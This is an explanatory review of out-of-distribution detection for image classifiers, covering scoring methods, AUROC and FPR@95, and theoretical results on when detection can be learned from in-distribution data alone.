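# Whether out-of-distribution detectors can guarantee correct detection, and for which pairs of datasets

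## What a detector must do and what a guarantee would mean

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution behind a machine-learning model's training data. Inputs that do come from that distribution are in-distribution (ID). The task matters because an ordinary classifier cannot decline an input. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. The probabilities it assigns to cat and dog must add up to one, so it will label the airplane a cat or a dog, possibly with high confidence. A working detector would flag the picture, so the surrounding system could discard the prediction or hand the picture to a person.

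According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the term "out-of-distribution detection" in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). They also showed how to test detectors with little effort by training a classifier on one public dataset and then feeding it a different one as the unfamiliar data. Such a dataset pairing is written ID to OOD, with the in-distribution (training) dataset first. In CIFAR-10 to SVHN, for instance, the classifier is trained on small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and the unfamiliar data are photographs of house numbers.

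An input can be unusual without being OOD. If the training distribution contains a few photographs of hairless cats among many of ordinary cats, a photograph of a hairless cat is an ID input from a low-density region. Detecting such inputs is the task of anomaly detection, a related field.

### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of mistake

Nearly all detectors use a scoring function $S(x)$ that measures how unfamiliar an input $x$ is, and flag the input if $S(x) \ge \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a threshold that the designer picks. (Many published scores are instead high for familiar inputs, but a minus sign converts them to this form.) A false alarm is an ID input that the detector flags, and a miss is an OOD input that it accepts. Raising $\lambda$ means fewer false alarms and more misses.

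Because the threshold is a matter of choice, researchers usually report a number that does not depend on it. The AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(S(x_{\text{OOD}}) > S(x_{\text{ID}})\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(S(x_{\text{OOD}}) = S(x_{\text{ID}})\big).$$

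An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier trained on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), it gave the digit it scored highest an average probability of 91%, even though the noise contained no digit. The AUROC was still 0.90 because real digits usually got even higher probabilities.

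FPR@95 instead fixes the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, and measures the share of OOD inputs it misses. FPR stands for "false positive rate", and this definition treats ID inputs as the positive class, as Li and colleagues do. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark that covers nearly 40 methods, treats OOD inputs as the positive class. Read literally, its FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs, so the same label can refer to different quantities in different papers.

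How far apart AUROC and misses can lie is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written $N(0,1)$, that OOD scores follow $N(2.33,1)$, and that the detector flags high scores. The difference between a random OOD score and a random ID score then has mean 2.33 and variance 2, so

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2.33}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.95,$$

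where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of $N(0,1)$. That looks like a strong detector. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is 1.645, and the share of OOD inputs below it is $\Phi(1.645 - 2.33) \approx 0.25$. The detector misses a quarter of what it exists to catch. Moving the threshold does not rescue it: to bring misses down to 1% the designer has to lower $\lambda$ to about 0, and at that point half of all ID inputs set off the alarm.

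The problem is worse when OOD inputs are rare, and Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is a poor guide when ID and OOD inputs have very different base rates. If one input in a thousand is OOD, the example detector with a threshold of 1.645 raises about 50 false alarms per thousand inputs and catches 0.75 OOD inputs on average, so fewer than 2% of the inputs it flags are OOD.

Real detectors can miss more than these bell curves predict. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) tested detectors with CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset and SVHN, a set of house-number images, as the OOD dataset. A baseline that scores inputs by the classifier's highest class probability had an AUROC of 0.899. At 95% ID acceptance it missed 68% of the house numbers, whereas two normal curves of equal width with that AUROC would imply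 misses of about 44%. The full version of their proposed method reached an AUROC of 0.991 and missed under 4%, so a detector can do well on both measures, at least on this pair.

### What counts as out-of-distribution

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) treats data as pairs of an input $X$ and a label $Y$, and distinguishes two kinds of distribution shift. Semantic shift changes the distribution of labels, typically by adding new classes, as with the airplane. Covariate shift changes how the inputs look but leaves the labels valid. For example, a blurred photograph or a drawing of a dog still shows a dog.

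Yang and colleagues argue that detectors for most image classifiers should detect semantic shift, since a good classifier should handle blur. They allow exceptions such as medical imaging, where caution may call for rejecting anything that deviates from the training data. The full-spectrum detection setting in *OpenOOD v1.5* counts a blurred dog as ID, so flagging it is a false alarm. The distinction matters in practice because *ImageNet-OOD*, which uses a test set built to isolate new classes, found that existing detectors are more sensitive to covariate shift than to semantic shift.

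The border between ID and OOD images can also be hard to place. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the CIFAR-10 test images in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. These results don't show at which step the images stop being ID.

OOD data are called near-OOD if they closely resemble the ID data and far-OOD if they hardly resemble them. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, *OpenOOD v1.5* sorts OOD datasets by what their pictures show. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two other collections of everyday objects, are near-OOD, and datasets of digits, house numbers, textures and scenes are far-OOD. For ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, *OpenOOD v1.5* found no clear semantic line between near and far, so it sorted the OOD datasets by how well existing detectors did on them. The finding that far-OOD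 data are easier to detect on ImageNet is therefore partly a result of how the groups were defined.

### Three families of scores

The oldest family in deep learning reads the score off the classifier's own uncertainty. A classifier computes a number $z_k$ (a logit) for each class $k$ and turns these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function. The detector then takes the largest:

$$\text{MSP}(x) = \max_k\, p(y=k \mid x), \qquad p(y=k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

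A detector based on maximum softmax probability (MSP) flags an input when its MSP is low. MSP measures label uncertainty, the doubt about which known class an input belongs to. If the logits are 4 for "cat" and 0 for "dog", the MSP is 0.98, whether the picture shows a cat or an airplane.

Generative models offer a more direct route. They fit a probability density $p_\theta(x)$ to the training inputs themselves, with or without labels, and the detector flags an input when

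$$\log p_\theta(x) < k$$

for some cut-off $k$. The quantity on the left is the log-likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trace the idea to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop and give its rationale: where the density is low, the classifier probably saw too few examples to make a reliable decision. They also point out that the density at a single input is not a probability. To get one, somebody has to integrate the density over a region.

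The Mahalanobis score of Lee and colleagues combines the two approaches. It fits a density, but to the classifier's internal features $f(x)$, the activations just before the final layer, and not to the pixels. For each class $c$ the method computes the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of the training images, along with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share. The score is

$$M(x) = \max_c\; -\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\!\top} \Sigma^{-1} \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

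Up to a factor of one half and a constant, $M(x)$ is the log-density of a Gaussian centred on the nearest class mean, so a low $M(x)$ means that the features are improbable under the fitted Gaussians. The choice of Gaussians is partly justified because, if the features of each class were Gaussian with a shared covariance, Bayes' rule would give exactly a softmax classifier. But a softmax classifier does not imply that the features have this form, and Lee and colleagues say only that they "might". They support the assumption with an experiment in which classifying images by the nearest Gaussian was about as accurate as using the softmax.

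### Four things that go by the name of guarantee

*Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) treats a detector as a hypothesis test on a single input. The null hypothesis is that $x$ comes from the ID distribution $P$, and the alternative is that it comes from some other distribution $Q$. The false-alarm rate is the size of the test. The power is the share of OOD inputs that the test detects, so the miss rate is one minus the power. A guarantee would be an inequality about these rates that holds before anyone has seen the OOD data, and its strength would depend heavily on which $Q$ it covers.

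Under a universal guarantee, the most ambitious kind, the detector misses at most a share $\beta$ of inputs from any $Q$ other than $P$ and flags at most a share $\alpha$ of ID inputs. Both limits are needed because a detector that flags everything misses nothing. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath count any distribution that differs from $P$ as OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* uses a narrower definition, which requires a region that holds nearly all the probability of $Q$ and practically none of $P$. A detector that flags this region is near-perfect for that $Q$. But the region can differ from one $Q$ to the next, and the designer has to choose one rule without knowing which $Q$ will turn up, so a good detector can exist for each $Q$ without any single detector being good for all of them.

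A class guarantee bounds the misses only for a stated set of OOD distributions, such as images that differ from the ID images in both content and style. Theorems on when detection is learnable, such as those in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), concern guarantees of this sort. "Learnable" means that the detector approaches the best performance its family of functions allows as ID data accumulate, and that performance may still include misses. No theorem can establish whether the inputs in deployment will belong to the stated class.

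A false-alarm guarantee limits only the share of ID inputs that the detector flags, for example to at most 5%, and does not limit misses. Held-out ID data are enough to set this limit. The guarantee helps keep a system available, but a worthless detector can satisfy it. A detector that flags 5% of all inputs at random meets the limit and misses 95% of OOD inputs.

The last of the four is a measured score on one pairing, such as an AUROC of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 to SVHN, and it is the only one that a benchmark provides. With many test images the score can be precise, but only for further images of the same two kinds. *OpenOOD v1.5* tests each CIFAR-10 detector against six OOD datasets, and an average over those six pairings describes only them. Hendrycks and Gimpel's early results show that the score on one pairing can be a poor guide to the score on another. Their baseline, on a model trained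 to tag parts of speech in the *Wall Street Journal*, had an AUROC of 0.80 against tweets and 0.61 against blog posts. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) reports that the detectors of its day performed close to chance on realistic high-dimensional images.

Even the score on a single pair of datasets can overstate a detector's performance. According to *OpenOOD v1.5*, several earlier works, including Lee and colleagues', used test samples to choose their detectors' settings, which gives the designer knowledge of the OOD data that a deployed system would lack. Lee and colleagues do report that their method keeps its performance when they tune it without OOD examples.

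### The positions in dispute

Much of the argument began with detectors failing on pairs of datasets that people can easily tell apart. Nalisnick and colleagues found that generative models trained on CIFAR-10, which contains images of animals and vehicles, give higher likelihoods to images of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Researchers have drawn different lessons from such results.

A general guarantee is impossible. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove that every test of this kind does no better than chance against some OOD distributions, and Fang and colleagues conclude that we should not expect any detector to work universally. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion for detectors based on density models. Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on classifiers measure unusual features or uncertainty about labels, neither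 of which is the same as being OOD, and that small changes to the scoring rule cannot fix this.

Others think these faults can be repaired. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) attributes the high likelihoods to a bias towards simple images and reports that correcting for complexity yields detectors as good as or better than the best of the time. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath partly agree. They attribute the house-number failure to errors in the fitted model. Their impossibility proof does not rule out a repair, because a detector can be useless against some contrived distribution and still be fixable for the distributions people care about.

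A third group accepts guarantees that are not universal. Fang and colleagues give conditions under which detection is learnable, and methods that control false alarms need no OOD data. Such guarantees are useful to the extent that their conditions match those where the detector is used.

Guérin and colleagues argue that a runtime monitor, a component that checks a deployed model's predictions and rejects unsafe ones, should catch the model's errors, and that OOD detection is only a stand-in for this. In their view, a monitor should accept a brightened photograph of a cat if the classifier still labels it correctly, and should reject an ordinary one that the classifier labels a dog.

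## When detection can be learned from ID data, and when it cannot

No detector can guarantee correct detection for every OOD distribution. Suppose a detector with a fixed threshold accepts 95% of inputs from the ID distribution $P$, and let $A$ be the set of inputs it accepts, so $P(A) = 0.95$. Let $Q$ be the distribution produced by drawing inputs from $P$ and discarding those the detector flags. $Q$ differs from $P$ because it never produces the flagged 5%, so it counts as OOD if every distribution other than $P$ does. The detector accepts all inputs from $Q$, which is a miss rate of 100%. More ID data or a different detector would not help, because a new $Q$ could be constructed in the same way.

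Each input from this $Q$ is an ordinary ID input, so nobody wants it flagged, and one can fairly object to a definition of OOD that includes it. But the argument also works with inputs that are not ordinary. If $A$ extends outside the support of $P$ (the region where $P$ has probability), the detector just as easily misses a distribution that lies entirely in the part of $A$ outside the support. To prevent this, a designer has to know exactly where the ID inputs end, or know something about where the OOD inputs can be.

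### Knowing the ID distribution exactly is not enough

So far the argument deals with one threshold at a time. Zhang and colleagues prove that any given score has OOD distributions that no threshold can catch, even if the designer of the score knows $P$ exactly. A score $\varphi$ compresses an input into a single number. A 32 × 32 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers, so many images will share a score. The proof constructs $Q$ by keeping the distribution of scores as it is and moving probability around among inputs that have the same score. Then, for any set $F$ of scores that the detector might flag,

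$$Q\big(\varphi(x) \in F\big) = P\big(\varphi(x) \in F\big).$$

The left-hand side is the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches, and the right-hand side is its false-alarm rate. They are equal at every threshold, so the detector performs no better than chance. The proof requires only that inputs with the same score can be rearranged to some extent, so it does not apply to a score that gives every input a different value.

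Zhang and colleagues illustrate this in two dimensions. $P$ is a standard bivariate normal distribution, a round cloud centred on the origin, and the score is the log-density, which depends only on a point's distance from the origin. To get $Q$, they draw a point from $P$ and, if its coordinates have opposite signs, flip the sign of the second one. The points of $Q$ all lie in two of the four quadrants, so the two clouds look different on a plot, but flipping a sign doesn't change a point's distance from the origin. The log-density therefore cannot separate the two clouds, and neither can any score computed from it.

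Although this $Q$ is artificial, the theorem implies that every score is useless against some OOD distributions. It therefore makes little sense to ask which of two scores is better without specifying which OOD distributions matter.

The $Q$ in the example also produces points that $P$ could have produced. Zhang and colleagues show that whenever this can happen, no detector is free of error. We can exclude such cases by considering only OOD distributions whose support is disjoint from that of the ID distribution, but whether that is enough depends on what an algorithm can learn from ID data alone.

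### What it means for detection to be learnable

Fang and colleagues worked out a theory of this in a 2022 conference paper, mainly about risk, and added results for AUROC in the 2024 journal version. They call an ID distribution together with an OOD distribution a domain, and a set of domains a domain space. The domain space contains everything that the designer considers possible. If $\alpha$ is the share of test inputs that are OOD and every mistake costs 1, the risk of a detector $h$ is

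$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{false-alarm rate} + \alpha \cdot \text{miss rate}.$$

(The full definition also charges for confusing one ID class with another. The difficulty shows up already with a single ID class.)

An algorithm $\mathbf{A}$ receives $n$ ID samples $S$ and outputs a detector from some set $\mathcal{H}$, for example all the detectors that a neural network of a certain size can represent. Detection is learnable under risk if there is an algorithm and a sequence $\epsilon(n)$ that shrinks to zero such that, for every domain $D$ in the space,

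$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\Big[R_D(\mathbf{A}(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\Big] \le \epsilon(n).$$

The difference in the brackets is the excess risk, which compares the algorithm's detector with the best detector in $\mathcal{H}$ for that domain. Picking that best detector would require knowing the OOD distribution. The same $\epsilon(n)$ has to work for all domains. Learnability under AUROC has the same form, but the brackets contain the best achievable AUROC minus the AUROC of the algorithm's output.

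In ordinary supervised learning, algorithms can meet this kind of definition without any assumption about the distribution, as long as $\mathcal{H}$ is not too rich. The training sample in that setting comes from the test distribution. In OOD detection, the sample lacks part of the test distribution, which is enough to make the result fail.

### Overlapping supports

Suppose that ID inputs are uniform on $[0,1]$ and that 80% of test inputs are OOD. The designer believes the OOD inputs are uniform either on $[0.5, 1.5]$, which overlaps with the ID range, or on $[2,3]$, which is far from it. A sensible detector accepts everything below 0.5 and flags everything above 1. The designer must still choose what share $f$ of the interval $[0.5,1]$ the detector should flag.

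If the OOD inputs overlap, false alarms cost $0.2 \times 0.5 \times f = 0.1f$ and misses cost $0.8 \times 0.5 \times (1-f) = 0.4(1-f)$. The total is smallest at $f=1$, where it is 0.1, so the excess risk is

$$0.1f + 0.4(1-f) - 0.1 = 0.3(1-f).$$

If the OOD inputs are far away, $f=0$ misses none of them and is the best choice. The excess risk is $0.1f$. The larger of the excess risks in the two cases is smallest at $f = 0.75$, where both equal 0.075, because any other $f$ increases one of them.

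ID data cannot improve on this. The ID distribution is the same in both cases, so any algorithm trained on ID samples will on average flag the same share of the overlap in each. However many samples it gets, its worst-case excess risk stays at 0.075 or more, but the definition requires that risk to go to zero.

Here the designer knew $\alpha$ but not the OOD distribution. It is just as bad to know the OOD distribution but not $\alpha$. If the OOD inputs are certain to be uniform on $[0.5,1.5]$ and make up 80% of the test data, the detector should flag the overlap. If they make up only 20%, false alarms there cost 0.4 and misses cost 0.1, so the detector should accept it. ID samples contain no information about $\alpha$ either. Fang and colleagues turn this into a general test, which they call the linear condition:

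$$\inf_{h} R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_{h}(\text{false-alarm rate}) + \alpha \inf_{h}(\text{miss rate}) \quad \text{for all } \alpha \in [0,1).$$

In words, the condition is that the detectors in $\mathcal{H}$ can approach the lowest possible false-alarm rate and the lowest possible miss rate at the same time. For one fixed pair of distributions with unknown $\alpha$, detection is learnable exactly when this condition holds. If the supports overlap and $\mathcal{H}$ can reach zero false alarms and zero misses separately, the right-hand side is zero but the left-hand side is not, so the condition fails. From this they prove that detection is never learnable over the space of all domains, except in the trivial case where all the detectors in $\mathcal{H}$ flag the same inputs.

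AUROC does not depend on $\alpha$, and using it avoids the problem for the two possibilities above. A score that increases from 0 to 3 gives the best possible AUROC in both cases, 0.875 and 1. But the problem remains when two OOD distributions require opposite rankings. Let the OOD inputs be uniform either on $[0.5,1.5]$ or on $[-0.5,0.5]$. The score should rank the upper half of $[0,1]$ as more unfamiliar in the first case and the lower half in the second. The best AUROC is 0.875 in each case, but any single score falls short of it by at least 0.125 in one of them. Fang and colleagues prove more generally that, over all domains, detection is not learnable under AUROC if the available scores include two that rank some pair of inputs in opposite orders.

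### Disjoint supports

If no OOD input could have come from the ID distribution, each domain has a perfect detector, which accepts inputs in the support of the ID distribution and flags all others. Fang and colleagues show that detection can still be unlearnable, because $\mathcal{H}$ may not contain that detector.

For example, let $\mathcal{H}$ contain the detectors that accept one interval and flag the rest. ID inputs are 1 or 3 with equal probability, and OOD inputs are always 2. Any interval that contains 1 and 3 also contains 2, so the best detector either accepts all three numbers, with risk $\alpha$, or rejects 2 and one of the ID values, with risk $(1-\alpha)/2$. Accepting all three is better if $\alpha$ is below one third and worse if it is above, but the algorithm cannot determine $\alpha$. The linear condition therefore fails again, even though the ID and OOD inputs do not overlap.

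A richer $\mathcal{H}$ would solve this example but would fail on others. The standard measure of the richness of a set of detectors is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that the detectors can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. For intervals it is 2. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable over all domains with disjoint supports if the VC dimension of $\mathcal{H}$ is finite, every input is flagged by at least one detector in $\mathcal{H}$, and there is no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have finite VC dimension. In supervised learning, by contrast, a finite VC dimension normally implies that learning is possible.

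A similar result holds for AUROC. Detection is not learnable once the number of possible inputs reaches $(28d+14)\log(14d+7)$, where $d$ is a VC dimension that measures how many pairwise comparisons the scores can set independently. The proof again assumes that, for any input, some scoring function in the set ranks it as the most unfamiliar, which holds for many networks.

### The positive results of Fang and colleagues

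Both theorems about disjoint supports assume a large number of possible inputs, so they don't rule out learnability when the number of inputs is finite. In that case, with one ID class, detection over all domains with disjoint supports is learnable under risk if and only if $\mathcal{H}$ contains every possible detector, except perhaps the one that flags everything. (This assumes that $\mathcal{H}$ includes the detector that accepts everything and can flag any given input.) Fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds into every unit of the next layer, can meet this condition if they are large enough. For such networks, Fang and colleagues find that some architecture makes detection over these domains learnable, under both risk and AUROC, if and only if the set of possible inputs is finite. The same holds for detectors that threshold a network's maximum softmax probability, and Fang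 and colleagues see this as theoretical support for such methods.

Digital images are finite in number, so the condition holds for them. But the way to use it is to memorise. An algorithm can accept exactly the inputs that occurred in the training data, and with disjoint supports it will never miss. Its false alarms are the ID inputs it has not seen yet. If there are $m$ possible inputs with ID probabilities $p_i$, the expected false-alarm rate after $n$ samples is

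$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i(1-p_i)^n \le \frac{m}{e\,n}.$$

To push this bound below 5%, $n$ has to be more than seven times $m$. For 32 × 32 colour images with 256 levels per colour value, $m = 256^{3072}$, or about $10^{7398}$, so the theorem is correct but of no practical use for such images. Its support for softmax scores is also limited, because it shows only that suitable network weights exist and that some algorithm finds them from ID data. Ordinary classifier training, which only tries to get the labels right, may not be that algorithm.

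Fang and colleagues also study domain spaces with finitely many ID distributions, because researchers have only finitely many ID datasets, such as CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If the input space is bounded, detection in these spaces is learnable under risk exactly when a compatibility condition holds. For each ID distribution and each $\epsilon > 0$, $\mathcal{H}$ must contain a single detector whose ID risk is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible, and whose miss rate is within $\epsilon$ of the lowest possible for every OOD distribution that the space pairs with that ID distribution. The excess risk then shrinks at nearly the rate $1/\sqrt{n}$. Fang and colleagues could not find a matching theorem for AUROC.

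The uniform example fails the compatibility condition because no detector can accept all of $[0,1]$ and also catch everything on $[0.5,1.5]$. If the nearer OOD distribution moved to $[1.2, 2.2]$, the detector that accepts exactly $[0,1]$ would satisfy the condition. The condition assumes that each ID distribution on the list has a detector that works well against all the OOD distributions in question, so the samples are needed only to identify the ID distribution. A deployed system may receive images from a distribution that is on no list, so having a few datasets on disk is not the same as having a short list of distributions.

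Fang and colleagues get a further result by assuming that the data fill a known region fairly evenly, meaning that an equal mixture of ID and OOD data has a density between $1/b$ and $b$ throughout the region, for some constant $b$. Detection is then learnable if $\mathcal{H}$ contains a perfect detector for each domain and is not too rich. The reason is easiest to see when the supports are disjoint. The algorithm can choose the detector with the smallest accepted region that still covers the ID samples. If that region leaves out a share $\epsilon$ of the ID probability, it leaves out a volume of at most $\epsilon b/2$, because the ID density is at least $2/b$. Since the accepted region is no larger than the ID support, it contains at most the same volume of OOD territory. The OOD density there is at most $2b$, so the miss rate is at most $b^2\epsilon$. The argument fails if the OOD inputs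 are all of one kind and cluster in a small part of the region, as a dataset of house numbers presumably would in the space of all images.

### What changes if the algorithm can keep sampling

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) argue in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that these results are more pessimistic than practice suggests, partly because of how learnability is defined. Fang and colleagues require one $\epsilon(n)$ for all domains, so the designer can say in advance how many samples are enough. Garov and Chaudhuri call this uniform learnability. Under their weaker notion, non-uniform learnability, the algorithm receives an error tolerance $\epsilon$ and a failure probability $\delta$, and draws as many ID samples as it needs. It must always stop eventually, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ its detector's risk must be within $\epsilon$ of the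 best possible risk. The number of samples can vary across domains without limit.

Their algorithms consider every domain in the space that could have produced the samples, and accept an input only if it lies outside the OOD support in all of these domains. If the true domain is in the space, such a detector never misses an OOD input. It may raise many false alarms, but the algorithm can measure their rate on fresh ID samples and keep sampling until it is low enough, which is why it helps to drop the fixed sample size.

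How bad things can get with a fixed sample size is the subject of their no-free-lunch theorem. Suppose that an algorithm may draw $N$ samples, and that the domain space allows every division of some $3N$ inputs into ID and OOD. Pick $2N$ of these inputs at random, make them the equally likely ID inputs, and let the other $N$ be the OOD inputs. The samples show at most $N$ of the ID inputs. At least $N$ others remain, mixed up with the $N$ OOD inputs, and nothing in the data separates them. Flagging all the unseen inputs costs at least $(1-\alpha)/2$ in false alarms, and accepting them all costs $\alpha$ in misses. Flagging only some of them doesn't help, so on some domain the expected risk is at least

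$$\min\Big\{\alpha,\ \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\Big\}.$$

If the domain space allows such divisions for arbitrarily large sets of inputs, and lets probability be distributed in any way within the supports, no sample size is enough. For $\alpha$ up to one third, the bound equals $\alpha$, which is the risk of a detector that never flags an input as OOD.

The proof also applies to a finite set of $m$ inputs as long as $N$ is at most $m/3$. So the finite-input guarantee of Fang and colleagues cannot take effect, with any algorithm, until the training set has more than $m/3$ samples.

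Garov and Chaudhuri summarise what they can prove under five sets of assumptions:

| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable | Uniformly learnable |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports at least a known distance $\tau$ apart | Yes | Yes, if the ID support has a known maximum diameter |
| Disjoint supports, and a Hölder-continuous density for the ID data or for the OOD data | Yes | Yes, if the ID support has a known maximum diameter |
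| Disjoint supports, convex ID support | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
| Disjoint supports, convex ID support, ID data with a density | Yes | No, even with a known maximum diameter |

**Disjoint supports.** In Fang and colleagues' negative theorem, detection fails because $\mathcal{H}$ is limited. Garov and Chaudhuri allow every possible detector and an unlimited number of samples, and detection is still not learnable. Their proof compares the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$ with distributions that have a tiny gap somewhere in $[0,1]$, where the gap contains a single OOD point. However many samples the algorithm draws before stopping, they would probably not reveal a small enough gap. To catch the OOD point in every such gap, the algorithm would have to flag nearly every point of $[0,1]$, and then it fails when there is no gap. Any compromise has a risk of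 at least $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ on some domain. With 1% OOD data, that bound is 0.0099, while accepting everything has a risk of 0.01.

The same construction disproves a conjecture of Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable if $\mathcal{H}$ is simple enough for supervised learning and contains a near-optimal detector for each domain. The detectors that accept all of $[0,1]$ except one point have VC dimension 1, and one of them is perfect for each of these domains, but no algorithm can learn which point to leave out.

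**A known gap.** If every OOD input is more than $\tau$ away from every ID input, the algorithm can accept everything within $\tau$ of a training sample and never miss. False alarms disappear as the samples fill the ID support. For a uniform guarantee, the designer also needs a limit $R$ on the diameter of that support. The proof covers the support with at most $M = (2\sqrt{k}R/\tau)^k$ small cubes, where $k$ is the number of dimensions. One sample in a cube is enough for the detector to accept the whole cube, so the algorithm only has to hit all the cubes that matter. It does so with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

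$$N \ge \frac{M}{\epsilon}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}.$$

With $\tau = R/10$, $M$ is 800 in two dimensions and about $10^{18}$ in ten. This is an upper bound, and real data that occupy only a thin part of the space would need fewer samples, but the number needed can rise quickly with dimension. Without the limit $R$, the ID support can consist of any selection from infinitely many points spaced $2\tau$ apart, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies.

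Fang and colleagues had already shown that far-OOD detection, defined by this kind of gap, is learnable when the input space is closed and bounded, and that a method based on distances to the nearest training samples achieves this. Garov and Chaudhuri require only that the ID support be bounded, and their result for non-uniform learning drops even that requirement.

**Hölder-continuous densities.** Fang and colleagues left near-OOD detection, where there may be no gap, as an open question. Garov and Chaudhuri replace the gap with a limit on how fast a density can change. A density $f$ is Hölder continuous with constants $C$ and $\gamma$ if

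$$|f(x)-f(y)| \le C\,|x-y|^{\gamma}$$

for all $x$ and $y$. Suppose that this holds for the ID density. It is zero at every OOD point, so within a distance $r$ of an OOD point it can be at most $Cr^{\gamma}$. Wherever the ID density is higher than that, no OOD input is within $r$. The algorithm can therefore estimate the density and accept the regions where it is high enough. It gives up the ID inputs in the thin border, but there are few of them. If the OOD density is the one that changes slowly, few OOD inputs can be close to ID inputs, and accepting small neighbourhoods around the training samples works.

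This condition improves on the gap condition because it lets the two supports touch, but it is more restrictive than it looks. The uniform density on $[0,1]$ violates it, because the density jumps from 1 to 0 at the edges. Garov and Chaudhuri mention the Gaussian as a standard distribution with a Hölder-continuous density, but a Gaussian's support is the whole space, so no OOD distribution can have a support disjoint from it.

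If the ID support is convex, it contains every point on a straight line between two ID inputs. An algorithm can therefore accept the convex hull of its samples, the smallest convex set that contains them, without ever accepting an OOD input. In one dimension the hull is the interval from the smallest sample to the largest, and this works well. In two dimensions the ID distribution might have 99% of its probability spread along the edge of a disc. The hull of any finite sample is then a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners, so it covers at most about 1% of the ID probability. OOD points could lie in the gaps between the polygon and the circle, so the bound of $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ applies again.

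If the ID support is convex and the ID distribution has a density, detection is non-uniformly learnable. The distribution cannot put any probability on the edge of the support, which has no area, so the convex hull of the ID sample eventually covers nearly all of the ID probability. However, no sample size fixed in advance is enough for every such distribution. The ID distribution can concentrate in tiny discs around some corners of a polygon, with OOD data around the others. The polygon can have any number of corners, so the no-free-lunch theorem applies again.

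### Whether a user could check the conditions

The diameter of the ID support is easy to bound. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, two 32 × 32 colour images are at most $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$ apart. We can also easily rule out a convex support, at least for photographs. If the support were convex, the average of any two training images would be a possible ID image, but averaging photographs of a frog and a truck gives a double exposure that the ID distribution would hardly produce.

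The assumption that the ID and OOD supports are disjoint is harder to verify. Zhang and colleagues find it reasonable for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, since one would not expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 distribution even with infinitely many samples, but they also call it untestable. The tiny-gap proof explains why ID data cannot show whether the supports are disjoint, and the OOD data are not available. For near-OOD pairings such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Fang and colleagues warn that the supports may overlap.

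A user who has some OOD examples can measure their distances to the ID samples. The smallest distance is an upper limit on $\tau$, and further examples can only lower it, so they can show that a claimed gap is too large but can never confirm it. If the assumed $\tau$ is too small, the detector needs more samples to keep false alarms down. If it is too large, the detector accepts OOD inputs that lie close to the training data, and the check on fresh ID samples will not reveal this, because a larger $\tau$ lowers the false-alarm rate. The Hölder constants can't be confirmed from data either, because no finite sample shows how sharply a density changes between the sampled points. A value of $C$ that is too small makes the algorithm accept inputs it should reject.

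Many practical methods measure distance between a network's internal features, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that a well-trained network may provide the separation that raw pixels lack. But a network can also give an ID image and an OOD image the same features, in which case supports that were disjoint in pixel space overlap in feature space. The user can then only argue for a gap from how the data arise. Someone who knows which camera took the ID images and what else could appear in front of it may have good reasons to believe in a gap, but those reasons come from outside the data. With ID data alone, the user can bound only the false-alarm rate, and conformal methods rely on this.

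Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge that their results generally do not explain why detectors succeed on so many benchmarks. They suspect that the worst case is too strict a standard, since it lets an adversary choose the domain after seeing the algorithm, and they expect better results for the average case. Average-case results would help a designer who knows how often different kinds of OOD data occur, but an average over benchmark pairings would not provide those frequencies.

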